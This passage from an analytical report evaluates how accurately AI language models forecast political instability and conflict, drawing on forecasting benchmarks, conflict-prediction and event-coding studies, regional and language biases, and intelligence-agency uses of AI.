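*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead in the summer season was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine of ten in the spring.

Averaging the bots' forecasts helped only up to a point. In the spring, the best single bot trailed the professionals by 4.5 points and teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2, but larger teams did worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points. Weak bots make the median forecast less accurate, and averaging can't remove an error that all the models share, as they might if they had all learned about Chad from the same few articles.

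The Metaculus Cup is a looser contest, open to both people and AI systems. On 20 August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, and AFP reported in October that they had finished first and second. No AI had won the cup before. But rankings in the cup depend a lot on who takes part. *AI Forecasting in 2026* gives the example of a Metaculus bot that came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring cup, which put it in the top 3 percent, but it was also 33rd of the 54 entrants who had answered most of the questions.

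ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Templates generate the other half from data series, including ACLED's event data, so ForecastBench is the only one of these benchmarks with a built-in supply of conflict questions. In July 2026 the institute announced that the best systems, from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. AI systems had caught up on the data questions first, in May. The institute suggests that these questions may favour machines because they reward looking up a lot of data and calculating base rates.

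The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in July 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them with a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable every month. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, fairly objected to comparing constantly improving models with human forecasts from two years earlier.

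*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reanalysed 423,396 of ForecastBench's market forecasts. Forecasters, including the superforecasters, could see the current market price when they answered these questions. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 did worse than that price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for multiple tests. The institute behind ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models with and without the price. On an index where answering 50 percent every time scores 50, these models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9.

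Those baseline models lack the search tools of the tournament systems, and many are old, so 51.5 understates what a good system can do unaided. Still, a large part of the skill on market questions comes from the market price. A question about a coup in Chad may have no market, or one where a dozen people have bet a few dollars.

Near-parity on 99 general questions also leaves rare events almost untested, because a benchmark with few or no such surprises can't show who forecasts them better. Suppose one of the 99 questions had been about a coup that then happened, and the bots had given it a 1 percent chance and the professionals 5 percent. The bots would have lost about 161 points relative to the professionals on that question. Averaged over all 99, that is 1.6 points, more than the spring gap. If the coup hadn't happened, the bots would have gained about 4 points on the question.

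### Why tests on past events flatter the models

A live test takes months or years because the events have to happen first. Researchers can avoid the wait with a backtest, in which they ask a model to forecast an event whose outcome is already known. Statistical modellers do this all the time, and it works if they keep later data out of the model, which is much harder with a language model.

A model can get the answer to a past forecasting question from its training text. Suppose a researcher in 2026 asks a model to estimate, as of March 2023, the chance of civil war in Sudan within three months. War broke out that April, and any model trained since then has learned from many pages about it. Those pages can reveal the answer without containing the exact question. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes how events after the forecast date shape later text, so a 2024 article about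 refugees in Chad is enough to reveal the war in Sudan. The paper's remedy starts by comparing a model's errors on questions that resolved before its training ended with its errors on later ones, adjusting for difficulty with a measure such as the human crowd's forecast. Even then, some of the difference doesn't come from leakage, because a model's information is more out of date a year after its training ended than a month after.

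Later information can also reach the model through search. Researchers usually limit searches to pages from before the forecast date, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains why this fails. Publishers update old pages without changing the date, sidebars on old articles show current headlines, and the search engine may have the date wrong. Its ranking of old pages may also reflect later events, which could put an obscure report about a quarrel between two Sudanese generals at the top of the results.

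*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) measured leakage on almost 400 resolved questions. At least one page revealed the answer for 41 percent of the questions with Google's date filter on, and for 55 percent with DuckDuckGo's. The absence of news was sometimes a clue as well, since pages about a country where a coup had just happened would probably mention it. A model that read pages without leaks had a Brier score of 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time. A model that read badly leaking pages scored 0.10, which would look like real skill to anyone who didn't check for leaks.

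Researchers can look for leaks in the model's written reasons. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits those reasons into single claims and works out when each became known. It found substantial leakage both with ordinary instructions and with unfiltered search. Using frozen copies of the web from the forecast date would prevent leaks through search, but only questions that resolve after training has ended prevent leaks from the training data. The live results from Metaculus therefore deserve more trust than most of the older claims that a model had matched the best humans. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, many of those claims rested on backtests whose results live tests had not reliably reproduced by May 2026.

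### Tests on conflict itself

Few studies have tested language models on political violence. Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, asked GPT-4 and Llama 2 to forecast the next month's conflict in Ethiopia, Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran, for about 59 months per country between 2020 and 2024. The models chose one of four labels (escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace) and estimated the number of deaths, which the team also converted into a label. The models used only what they had learned in training in one version of the test, and in the other they also received a summary of the previous three months' news, two measures of its tone, and weekly death counts for the past 12 weeks.

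Using only what it learned in training, GPT-4 estimated deaths, and the labels based on those estimates were correct in 83 percent of months in Somalia and 75 percent in Sudan and Iran. But its macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for all labels with equal weight, was only 0.30 for Somalia and 0.21 for the other two.

In Sudan, GPT-4's average recall across the four labels was exactly 0.25. A program that gives the same label every month would get the same score, because it finds every case of one label and none of the other three. The precision and F1 figures fit this explanation, as do the results for the other countries (in Somalia, recall is one third, as it would be if only three labels occurred). GPT-4 apparently gave the same answer every month and was usually right because most months are alike. The 83 percent therefore seems to reflect a forecast of no change, although Nemkova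 and colleagues took it as a sign that GPT-4 had absorbed useful general patterns.

The paper's claim that retrieval helped is only partly sound. With retrieval, GPT-4's average error fell from 218 deaths a month to 94 for Israel and from 176 to 97 for Iran, but rose from 326 to 363 for Somalia. The paper reports that macro-F1 for Ethiopia rose from 0.2091 to 0.2710, but 0.2710 is the figure for Israel. In the paper's table, Ethiopia's macro-F1 is 0.2091 with and without retrieval, and every other GPT-4 figure for Ethiopia is also unchanged. The table for Llama 2 has errors too, including an accuracy of zero beside a weighted F1 of 0.47, which is impossible.

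The news summaries may also have contributed little to the gains for Israel and Iran. The extra material included recent death counts, and a forecast that repeated last month's deaths might have done as well, but the study did not include that comparison. Nemkova later made a similar comparison in 22 countries, and a plain regression on eleven features of recent violence beat both GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

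*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) is the conflict study with the newest models. It covers the American and Israeli attack on Iran, which began after the models' training had ended, so they could not have learned about the war in training. At each of 11 moments from 27 February to 6 March 2026, five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, read news published up to then. They answered 42 questions in total, such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz.

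The average score was 0.72, where 1 is perfect and answering 50 percent every time gives 0.5. The models did best on economic consequences, such as gas shortages after Qatar halted production (0.79). They did worst on whether the war would cross new thresholds and on leadership politics (0.67 each), and these topics are closer to the subject of an instability forecast. On whether more countries would join the war, Claude scored 0.35 and Gemini 0.42, both worse than answering 50 percent every time.

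The score is a poor measure because it rewards overconfidence. It is one minus the average gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. For events that happen 70 percent of the time, a forecaster who correctly says 70 percent can expect a score of 0.58, while one who always says 100 percent can expect 0.70. Li and colleagues acknowledge that bold answers can inflate the score, and they treat the numbers as secondary to their reading of the models' arguments. The main analysis compares the models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether 0.72 is better than a journalist or a simple rule would have scored.

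The study's screening of later news may not be perfect either. An answer about 28 February refers to the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader, which the study's timeline dates to 3 March. The quotation may have been misfiled, or a page may have changed after its publication date.

All 42 questions concern a single war, so they are far from 42 independent tests. Only the three for 27 February came before the fighting began, and by then the American military build-up was front-page news. The collection of articles, from outlets such as Reuters, the BBC and Al Jazeera, grew from 158 to 1,787 in a week. Chad has never had that kind of coverage, so the result does not transfer well to poorly documented countries.

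GPT-4, Llama 2, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are all several generations old, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each released stronger models than the ones Li and colleagues tested. The poor results from 2025 therefore don't show that a current system would do badly on the same tasks. It would probably do better, given how much the bots improved against the professionals within a year. But no published test has measured how much better, and we can't estimate it from the strong results on Tesla's deliveries.

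### How much the wording matters

The best evidence on how instructions affect forecasts comes from *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026). The study gave Llama 3.3 the same evidence on 310 two-week periods in Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, and varied only the instructions for using it. The evidence included conflict statistics and the forecasts of two statistical models. Llama had to predict whether deaths would exceed 130 percent of their recent level, which happened in 65 of the periods.

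The simplest instructions asked for a forecast straight away. Others asked the model to reconsider its answer first, either freely or after five set questions about the evidence. In the most elaborate version, the model chose its main source of uncertainty from a list that included conflicting sources and outdated evidence, then followed an instruction for that problem. In another version, the software picked the problem at random. The warning counts below are calculated from the published scores.

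| Instructions | Warnings (of 310) | Escalations with a warning (of 65) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer straight away | about 115 | 25 | 0.278 |
| Reconsider freely | about 157 | 33 | 0.297 |
| Answer five set questions, then reconsider | about 158 | 33 | 0.296 |
| Follow an instruction for a random problem | about 160 | 38 | 0.338 |
| Follow an instruction for the problem the model named | about 167 | 44 | 0.379 |
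| Warn every time, without a model | 310 | 65 | 0.347 |

With identical evidence, the system detected between 38 and 68 percent of escalations, depending on the instructions. For Ukraine, F1 was 0.09 when the model answered the five questions and 0.50 with the most elaborate instructions.

The two middle versions, with and without the five questions, have almost identical scores, but in 43 of the 310 cases (14 percent) one was right and the other wrong. An official who received a warning for Sudan from the version with the questions might have received none from the version without them. Each answer was a majority vote over three runs, which removes some of the random variation but not all of it.

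Warning every time, shown in the last row of the table, gives an F1 score of 0.347. Only the most elaborate version of the model scored higher, and its uncertainty range (0.322 to 0.436) includes 0.347. After a calibration step, every version had a Brier score of 0.165 or 0.166. A forecaster who always gave a probability of 21 percent, the share of periods that saw an escalation, would also have scored 0.166. The model's probabilities therefore gave almost no information about which periods would see an escalation.

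These versions differ in procedure as well as phrasing. Li and colleagues' study has an example closer to a simple change of wording. On 27 February, when asked whether the United States would strike Iran, the models generally described the situation as moving towards open conflict. Given the same articles but asked whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action, GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave that a higher probability than Claude did and described the build-up as leverage. An analyst who asked only the second question would have got a calmer picture the day before the attack. Asking the question both ways and comparing the answers is an easy check.

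Averaging over several wordings of the question would make the forecast steadier but hide that it depends on the wording, so a careful system would report the spread along with the average.

### Why a few onsets can't settle it

Even the test with 65 escalations had wide margins of error. The simplest version's F1 of 0.278 had a 95 percent interval from 0.200 to 0.353. Nemkova and Indukuri calculated that their test had about a 7 percent chance of detecting the difference they observed between the last two versions.

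There are far fewer onsets of instability to test forecasts against. If a system warned of 8 of the last 10 onsets, its recall is 80 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 44 to 97 percent, so it may catch nearly all onsets or miss about half of them. Forecasting more often doesn't help much, because monthly forecasts for 200 countries still cover only the same two or three onsets a year.

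At that rate, ten onsets would occur in about four years. A statistical model can stay unchanged for that long, and researchers can also test it on earlier decades. They can't safely test a language model on earlier decades because of leakage, and its developer will probably have replaced it several times before the four years are over. The four-year record would then combine forecasts from several models, and the one in use would have made only the most recent ones.

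## Why forecasts are worse for some regions

The accuracy scores in the previous section are mostly averages over many countries, so they can hide that a system does well on Israel and badly on Burkina Faso. The data can be wrong before a model makes a forecast. An attack may go unreported, coders may leave it out because it doesn't fit their rules, or software may put it in the wrong category. A language model may then base its forecast on the country's reputation instead of recent events.

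### Which events reach the record

Nemkova used an attention ratio to measure how unevenly the press covers conflict in 22 countries. The ratio is the number of news articles about conflict in a country divided by the number of conflict events there. The articles are those GDELT files under conflict codes, and the events come from ACLED. Both counts are monthly averages for January 2020 to February 2026.

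| Country | Articles per conflict event |
|---|---|
| Myanmar | 0.29 |
| South Sudan | 1.02 |
| Ukraine | 4.21 |
| Lebanon | 6.51 |
| Iran | 12.12 |
| Belarus | 15.34 |
| Israel | 63.9 |

Israel has about 220 times as many articles per event as Myanmar, which has one article for every three or four events. Ukraine has the most articles of any country in the study, 1.1 million, but only a moderate number per event because ACLED recorded 266,664 events there. The seven countries with two or fewer articles per event are Myanmar, Yemen, Burkina Faso, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Somalia and South Sudan.

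The ratio is a rough measure. Belarus and Poland have almost no conflict events, so ordinary political news gives them high ratios, and much of Poland's coverage concerned refugees from Ukraine. The gap among countries at war is smaller but still large. Ukraine gets about 15 times as many articles per event as Myanmar, and Iran about 42 times as many. A small protest and an air strike that kills dozens each count as one event. Nemkova treats GDELT as an index of mainly English-language news, but GDELT monitors many other languages, and the paper describes no language filter. However, ACLED probably misses more events where the press is weak, which would make the true gap wider than the measured one.

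For language models, the ratio is a rough guide to how much text about each war a model was trained on, since English makes up a large part of the training text. Statistical models can't learn from events that nobody recorded. *An agenda for addressing bias in conflict data* notes that reporters cover rural violence less thoroughly than urban violence, and *Advancing conflict research and response through satellite-derived data* adds that coverage varies with how open a regime is. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) uses experts' judgements to put probability ranges around UCDP's death tolls, but warns that those ranges can't include deaths in events that reporters missed completely.

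Missing events can also make a forecast look better than it is. Suppose armed men kill people every month in a district with no reporters and no phone signal. The record shows no killings, a model trained on it predicts none, and the scorer, who uses the same record, marks every forecast as perfect. Low error in a badly covered region is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts there are good.

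### What each dataset counts

The number of recorded events also depends on the dataset. *CEHA* (2024), a paper about conflict data for the Horn of Africa, lists about 1.3 million events in ACLED and 350,000 in UCDP's event dataset, and reports over 400 times as many events in GDELT as in ACLED. GDELT is much larger because it codes events automatically, while ACLED and UCDP differ largely because they have different rules for which events to include.

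UCDP records three kinds of deadly violence: fighting that involves a government, fighting between other organised groups, and attacks on civilians by an organised group. It includes a conflict or attacker only if it causes at least 25 deaths in a calendar year. A clan feud that kills 20 people a year would appear in ACLED, which has no minimum, but not in UCDP, so a region with many small feuds can look violent in ACLED and calm in UCDP.

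A stricter definition doesn't always produce a lower count. Critics from ACLED's side had said that the Pokot militias of Kenya were missing from UCDP. Öberg replied that UCDP lists nine conflicts between the Pokot and other groups in Kenya and Uganda from 1997 to 2020, with more than twice as many deaths as ACLED recorded. UCDP also counted over 162,000 deaths in the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region in 2022, more than in any other conflict that year, yet according to Öberg, ACLED's review of 2022 didn't mention it among the deadliest conflicts. Öberg chose these examples, so they may not be typical, but a model trained on a record of 2022 without most of the Tigray deaths would give a badly distorted picture of the region.

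The two projects also need different sources. Öberg explains that news of a massacre tends to spread from local reporters to national and then international outlets because many people want to read about it, while news of a small protest usually stays local. A project that tracks small events therefore depends much more on local reporting, which is more detailed but also more likely to take sides. Gaps are most likely for events without deaths. Öberg cites a comparison in Darfur in which none of the troop movements that a UN mission had logged matched one in ACLED.

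### How software labels an event

Software can read far more reports than people, in more languages, but with less checking. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested how well language models sort events in Nigeria and Cameroon into ACLED's six categories, which include battles, violence against civilians, protests and riots. The study used 1,000 events from each country between 2020 and 2024, half involving state forces and half involving other groups, and treated ACLED's own labels as correct.

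Four of the models were small general-purpose models that anyone can download. The researchers built the other two, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, by fine-tuning (further training) existing models on 81,104 African events from ACLED. The last two columns of the table cover Cameroon, where the sample had 339 battles and 362 attacks on civilians.

| Model | Accuracy, Nigeria | Accuracy, Cameroon | Battles labelled as attacks on civilians | Attacks on civilians labelled as battles |
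|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.4% | 61.8% | 62 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.5% | 68.8% | 35 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 79.3% | 69.9% | 16 | 6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 76.0% | 66.2% | 14 | 6 |
| AfroConfliBERT | 97.2% | 94.3% | 2 | 1 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 97.0% | 96.4% | 1 | 3 |

Every model did worse at labelling events in Cameroon than in Nigeria, and the general-purpose models made their mistakes mostly in one direction. Gemma labelled 18 percent of Cameroon's battles as attacks on civilians but never labelled an attack on civilians as a battle. If CAST, ACLED's forecasting tool, relied on Gemma's labels, it would overstate the danger to civilians in Cameroon and understate the fighting between armed groups.

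Some models were also biased in favour of state forces, though the study's headline figure exaggerates this. Muki and Owolabi report that models labelled events in Nigeria as attacks on civilians up to 36 percentage points less often when state forces were involved than when other groups were. They call this a bias in identical situations, but they compared only the overall share of events that got the label. AfroConfliBERT has a gap of 31 points even though it mislabelled only 28 of 1,000 events. Those mistakes could account for at most about 6 points of the gap, so the rest must reflect a real difference in ACLED's labels.

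The better measure is how often a model recognises attacks that ACLED recorded. In Nigeria, Mistral recognised attacks on civilians by state forces 22.5 points less often than attacks by other groups, and OLMo 12.5 points less often. Llama recognised both equally well, but was 17.7 points more likely to make a false accusation against a non-state group than against state forces. The pattern was less consistent in Cameroon, where Llama missed a slightly larger share of attacks by state forces than of attacks by other groups, but OLMo recognised state attacks 8.9 points more often.

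#### Changes of wording

Muki and Owolabi then changed single words in the descriptions and checked whether the label changed. The most quoted result is that adding "violating human rights" flipped 66.7 percent of labels in Cameroon, which is four cases out of six, with a 95 percent interval from 22 to 96 percent. The six cases were probably one event shown to each of the six models, because all the counts of this kind in the study are multiples of six.

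The results for Nigeria are firmer. Adding "unprovoked" flipped 21.1 percent of 114 labels and "using excessive force" flipped 19.3 percent, while neutral changes flipped 4.4 percent. In Cameroon the same two phrases made no significant difference, partly because neutral changes flipped 12.2 percent of labels. Not every flip is a mistake, since "using excessive force" is new information and could suggest that the victims were civilians. Still, government and rebel statements often contain such phrases, and a coder should distinguish an accusation from a description of what happened.

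The models' explanations usually didn't reveal why a label had changed. When new wording changed Llama's label for an event in Cameroon, Llama gave a new explanation 97.7 percent of the time, but the explanation cited the changed words only 18.2 percent of the time. For Mistral, the figures were 81.2 and 8.3 percent. An analyst reading these explanations would usually find a plausible argument about the event and no sign that an added phrase had changed the label.

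#### What fine-tuning fixed

Fine-tuning solved much of this. It raised accuracy above 94 percent in both countries, removed nearly all of the one-sided confusion between battles and attacks, and made the labels much less sensitive to wording. Rewording the text did not change any of AfroConfliBERT's labels in Cameroon.

The models still treated state forces and other groups differently in some cases. In Nigeria, AfroConfliLLAMA recognised the state's attacks 6.6 points less often than other groups' attacks. In Cameroon, AfroConfliBERT was instead 8.4 points more likely to falsely accuse state forces than other groups. In 8 of 20 events analysed, punctuation marks influenced AfroConfliBERT's answer more than any word did, so some of its steadiness may come from the layout of ACLED's text. The test used ACLED's short event summaries, the kind of text the two models had trained on, so they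 may do worse on newspaper articles.

A simpler remedy is to include a few labelled examples in the instructions, but the results were inconsistent. Five examples almost entirely removed Llama's bias towards labelling events in Cameroon as attacks on civilians, but the same approach raised the share of battles that OLMo mislabelled as attacks from 4 percent to 11 percent.

All six models are small, and larger ones from the leading companies would probably do better. But small models are cheap to run, which is one reason they were chosen for the study, and an aid agency or local monitoring group with little money might choose them for the same reason.

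### How the language of a question changes the answer

The language an analyst writes in can also change a model's factual answers. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2024), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, picked 50 Israeli air strikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish air strikes on Kurds from UCDP's data. For each strike, they gave GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, the date and place and asked how many people had died, 50 times in each side's language.

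On average, GPT-3.5 gave death tolls that were 34 percent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33 percent lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. It also denied the strike or described a different event far more often in the attacker's language, about seven times as often in Hebrew as in Arabic. Counting those answers as zero deaths would widen the gap to more than 50 percent.

The amount of text in each language doesn't explain this. Turkish and Hebrew were the attackers' languages, and the bias ran in the same direction for both, though Turkish has far more speakers than Kurdish and Hebrew has far fewer than Arabic. The researchers found only one Turkish news report that gave a death toll for any of the 50 Turkish strikes, so a model asked in Turkish had little information to draw on. Sometimes it described a different event, the killing of 13 Turkish captives in a cave.

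However, the higher figures in GPT-3.5's Arabic answers were inaccurate, well above the tolls in Arabic news reports, which roughly matched UCDP's. Steinert and Kazenwadel think the model confused minor strikes with famous ones, or with totals for a whole war. An analyst therefore can't correct the bias by trusting the model's answers in the language of the side that was attacked.

The researchers repeated the test on GPT-4 with ten strikes from each conflict and found an effect in the same direction. But both models are now old, and the researchers chose two conflicts where a language effect was especially likely. Retrieval should help, because a model given a reliable report doesn't need to recall the number. The problem may return, though, if the software searches only in the language of the question.

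### What models assume about a country

Nemkova ran the broadest test of regional differences, evaluating forecasts of escalation (deaths rising above 130 percent of their recent level) for all 22 countries in the attention study. Each of the 660 test cases is one country in one month, covering the last 30 months for each country, roughly September 2023 to February 2026. Nemkova split the countries into three groups by attention ratio.

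GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 answered once with only the country's name and the dates, and once with three monthly counts of ACLED events added. Nemkova compared them with a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, trained on 968 earlier cases. The regression used eleven figures on the previous 30 days of violence, such as total deaths, the worst single event and whether the trend was rising. It did not use the country's name. The table gives F1 scores.

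| Forecaster | Low coverage (210 cases, 53 escalations) | Medium coverage (330 cases, 74 escalations) | High coverage (120 cases, 5 escalations) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama 3.3, name and dates | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o, name and dates | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Llama 3.3, with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
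| GPT-4o, with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 low-coverage cases, so its score there is the same as the score for always predicting escalation. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 high-coverage cases, so it missed all five escalations, including Israel's in October 2023.

Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into types instead of forecasting. The results for single countries support this. By a calculation from the published scores, Llama gave the same answer in all 30 months for 18 of the 22 countries, and GPT-4o did so for 14. Here are some of them, for the run with only names and dates:

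| Country | Escalations in 30 months | Llama's warnings (correct) | GPT-4o's warnings (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 3 | 30 (3) | 30 (3) |
| Burkina Faso | 10 | 30 (10) | 30 (10) |
| Somalia | 7 | 30 (7) | 9 (1) |
| Ethiopia | 11 | 26 (9) | 0 |
| Lebanon | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Ukraine | 3 | 30 (3) | 14 (2) |
| Iran | 4 | 5 (1) | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 30 (1) | 0 |

#### How far the conclusion holds

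The study's design made constant answers almost inevitable. Both models' training ended during the six years it covered, so they had no information about current events for many of the test months. Given only a country's name and a date, a sensible forecaster would also give much the same answer for Myanmar every month. The choice of countries is more telling, because the models seem to have confused how violent a country is with how likely its violence is to rise. Myanmar and Ukraine got constant warnings but had only three escalations each in 30 months, since deaths rarely jump by 30 percent in a war that kills at a steady rate. Ethiopia had eleven escalations, and GPT-4o never warned of one.

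A country's reputation for war explains the pattern better than press coverage does. Llama gave a warning every month for Israel, which has the highest attention ratio, and for Ukraine. GPT-4o gave none for Ethiopia, Syria, Lebanon or Colombia, all in the medium group. Nemkova acknowledges that the study can't prove that coverage causes the errors, since outsiders can't see what the models trained on. The regression performed about equally well whatever the attention ratio, so poorly covered countries weren't simply harder to forecast from ACLED's data.

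The run with event counts was meant to test whether better information would fix the problem, but the comparison with the regression was uneven. The question was about deaths, but the models got only three numbers, none of them a death toll. Their counts stopped before the 30 days that the regression used, so they were at least a month older. The regression also had 968 past cases to learn from, while the models had none. Nemkova says that richer evidence might have improved the models' results.

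Even so, the extra information shouldn't have made the forecasts worse. With it, GPT-4o's warnings fell from 273 to 154, and the escalations it caught fell from 68 to 24. Only 16 percent of those 154 warnings were correct, while random warnings would have been correct 20 percent of the time. But in Myanmar, GPT-4o with event counts caught all three escalations with only five warnings, and in Ethiopia it caught three where it had caught none before.

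The regression also leads Llama by only 0.028 in overall F1, a difference that chance could easily produce with 132 escalations. In the low-coverage group, it scored no better than always answering "yes", but it was more useful, catching 34 of 53 escalations with 117 warnings instead of all 53 with 210. GPT-4o's score of zero in the high-coverage group depends on only five escalations, four in Iran and one in Israel. It answered "no" in all 120 cases there and was correct in 115.

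#### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have repeated the 22-country test on current models, and the 2026 study of the war in Iran does not compare regions. Retrieval may widen the gap between regions, because a search finds more about Israel than about Somalia. In the five-country test by Nemkova and colleagues, retrieval reduced GPT-4's errors for Israel and Iran but not for Sudan or Somalia.

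The best evidence that current models still rely on a country's reputation comes from satellite images. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave images from 43 disasters to 27 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and asked whether any buildings were damaged. The prompts differed only in a sentence naming a place. When the buildings were intact, the models reported damage 7.4 percent of the time with no place named, 12.6 percent when the prompt named the disaster site, and 2.5 percent when it named a place with no well-known disaster. Naming such a place also cut the detection of real damage from 68.5 percent to 54.5 percent.

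A second experiment concerned countries at war. Researchers showed the models 204 images of undamaged residential areas in 34 countries and asked, in separate requests, where each picture was taken and whether it showed damage. When the 14 models with downloadable weights mistook a peaceful country for a conflict-affected one, they reported damage 19.3 percent of the time, compared with 6.9 percent when they mistook it for another peaceful country. Their most common wrong guess was Ukraine, even for pictures from Canada. Naming a peaceful country in the request cut these models' damage reports from 12.8 percent to 3.3 percent, and naming a different conflict-affected country raised them to 15.0 percent. The 13 commercial models showed the same pattern with smaller changes.

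This test covers what models report about pictures and doesn't directly measure the size of errors in forecasts. But it resembles the part of Nemkova's result that is hardest to dismiss, because in both cases the name swayed the answer even though the models had relevant evidence. Naming the place and date of the disaster raised false alarms by 6.6 points even when Chen and colleagues supplied the true share of damaged buildings. Instructing the models to rely only on the image reduced the effect from 14.5 points to 3.3, but the models then missed much more of the real damage.

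Forecasters can check how much a country's name affects a forecast by giving the model the same evidence with and without the name. If the estimated probability of a coup in Mali falls sharply without the name, forecasters should ask whether the name adds useful knowledge, such as the country's history of coups, or only the country's reputation.

### Who bears the errors

People in countries where a model predicts escalation every month can't use its forecasts to see when the risk is higher. Both models predicted escalation in Myanmar in all 30 months, and 27 of those warnings were false. An aid agency couldn't have used them to decide when to move supplies, and its staff would probably have stopped reading them before the three months when escalation occurred. An investor or airline might instead trust the warnings and stay away, which would hurt people in the quiet months as well.

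The opposite error, a missed escalation, affects people in places that a model treats as stable or no worse than usual. With only names and dates, neither model warned of any of Lebanon's eight escalations or Colombia's six, so an agency relying on those forecasts alone would have had no advance notice. The Nigerian coding results show how this can also happen earlier, when events are coded. When software fails to recognise the army's attacks on civilians, people living near army bases look safer in the data than they are.

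The choice of score affects which countries are subject to which errors. A developer who picked the model with the best F1 score for low-coverage countries would choose Llama, which warned every time. Nemkova recommends publishing separate scores for countries with low, medium and high coverage. That would help, but it would still hide differences within each group. The medium group, for example, contains both Sudan, where GPT-4o always warned, and Ethiopia, where it never did.

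Users should therefore ask how many warnings a model gave for each country and how many were correct, and compare these figures with those of a simple rule. Nemkova tested a rule that warns when deaths in the past two weeks exceed 1.3 times those in the two weeks before. In the low-coverage countries, 33 percent of the rule's warnings were correct, compared with 25 percent of Llama's, although the rule uses only death counts. But it caught only 40 percent of the escalations, so beating it is a minimum standard.

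## How forecasts enter intelligence and aid decisions

In a government, a forecast usually goes to an intelligence analyst, who weighs it with other evidence and writes an assessment for a minister or president. The analyst can misstate a sound probability in that assessment. An aid agency may have agreed in advance to release money when a forecast reaches a set threshold, in which case it can skip the assessment, and a bad forecast can lead directly to spending.

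### Intelligence assessments

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in a speech in Washington that the agency had used AI to produce an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts differ on how much the AI did. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported that the agency had used AI to generate a report. Politico, in a story reposted by Simple News Channel (2026), called it the agency's "first-ever autonomous intelligence report", and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described it as written with no human involvement. None of the three gives the report's subject, so it may have had nothing to do with political instability. They also don't identify the model or say whether anyone checked the report.

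Ellis also said that within a couple of years, AI "coworkers" in all the agency's analysis software would draft key judgments, edit text, compare drafts with the agency's standards and flag trends. Within a decade, officers would manage teams of AI agents. He promised that people would still make the key decisions and that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". But key judgments are the conclusions at the top of an assessment, and a busy official may read nothing else, so software that drafts them has a good deal of influence over what the official believes.

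Another CIA tool, described in Nover's *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?*, is a chatbot that lets analysts question virtual versions of presidents and prime ministers. The agency had reportedly spent two years developing it. Such a tool is appealing for forecasting because a crackdown or a coup often depends on one person's choices. But a simulated president can draw only on what people have recorded about the real one, and a leader who fears a coup has good reason to hide that fear. No public test compares the chatbot's answers with what the leaders went on to do.

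RAND originally developed Integrated Strategic Forecasting (ISF) with Metaculus as a method for human forecasters. Experts write scenarios, break each one into drivers and observable signs, and turn the signs into questions with clear answers. Forecasters assign probabilities to the questions, and the experts use the results to revise the scenarios. RAND finished an AI forecasting system under the same name in February 2026. For The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict* (2026), it estimated a 20 percent chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year, which was higher than many experts would have said.

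The system made that forecast without classified intelligence or the human vetting of inputs and outputs that is normal when a government agency commissions a forecast. Anthony Vassalo, RAND's head of prediction technology, nevertheless called ISF "the better crystal ball" that policymakers had long wanted. That is a developer's opinion of a three-month-old system, and The Economist reported no record of past accuracy to support it.

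The Iran forecast can't supply such a record either. If the regime is still in power on 31 December, that will be consistent with the forecast, which gave it an 80 percent chance of surviving. The forecast also doesn't clearly conflict with the American intelligence view that regime change was unlikely, since US agencies use "unlikely" for probabilities of 20 to 45 percent.

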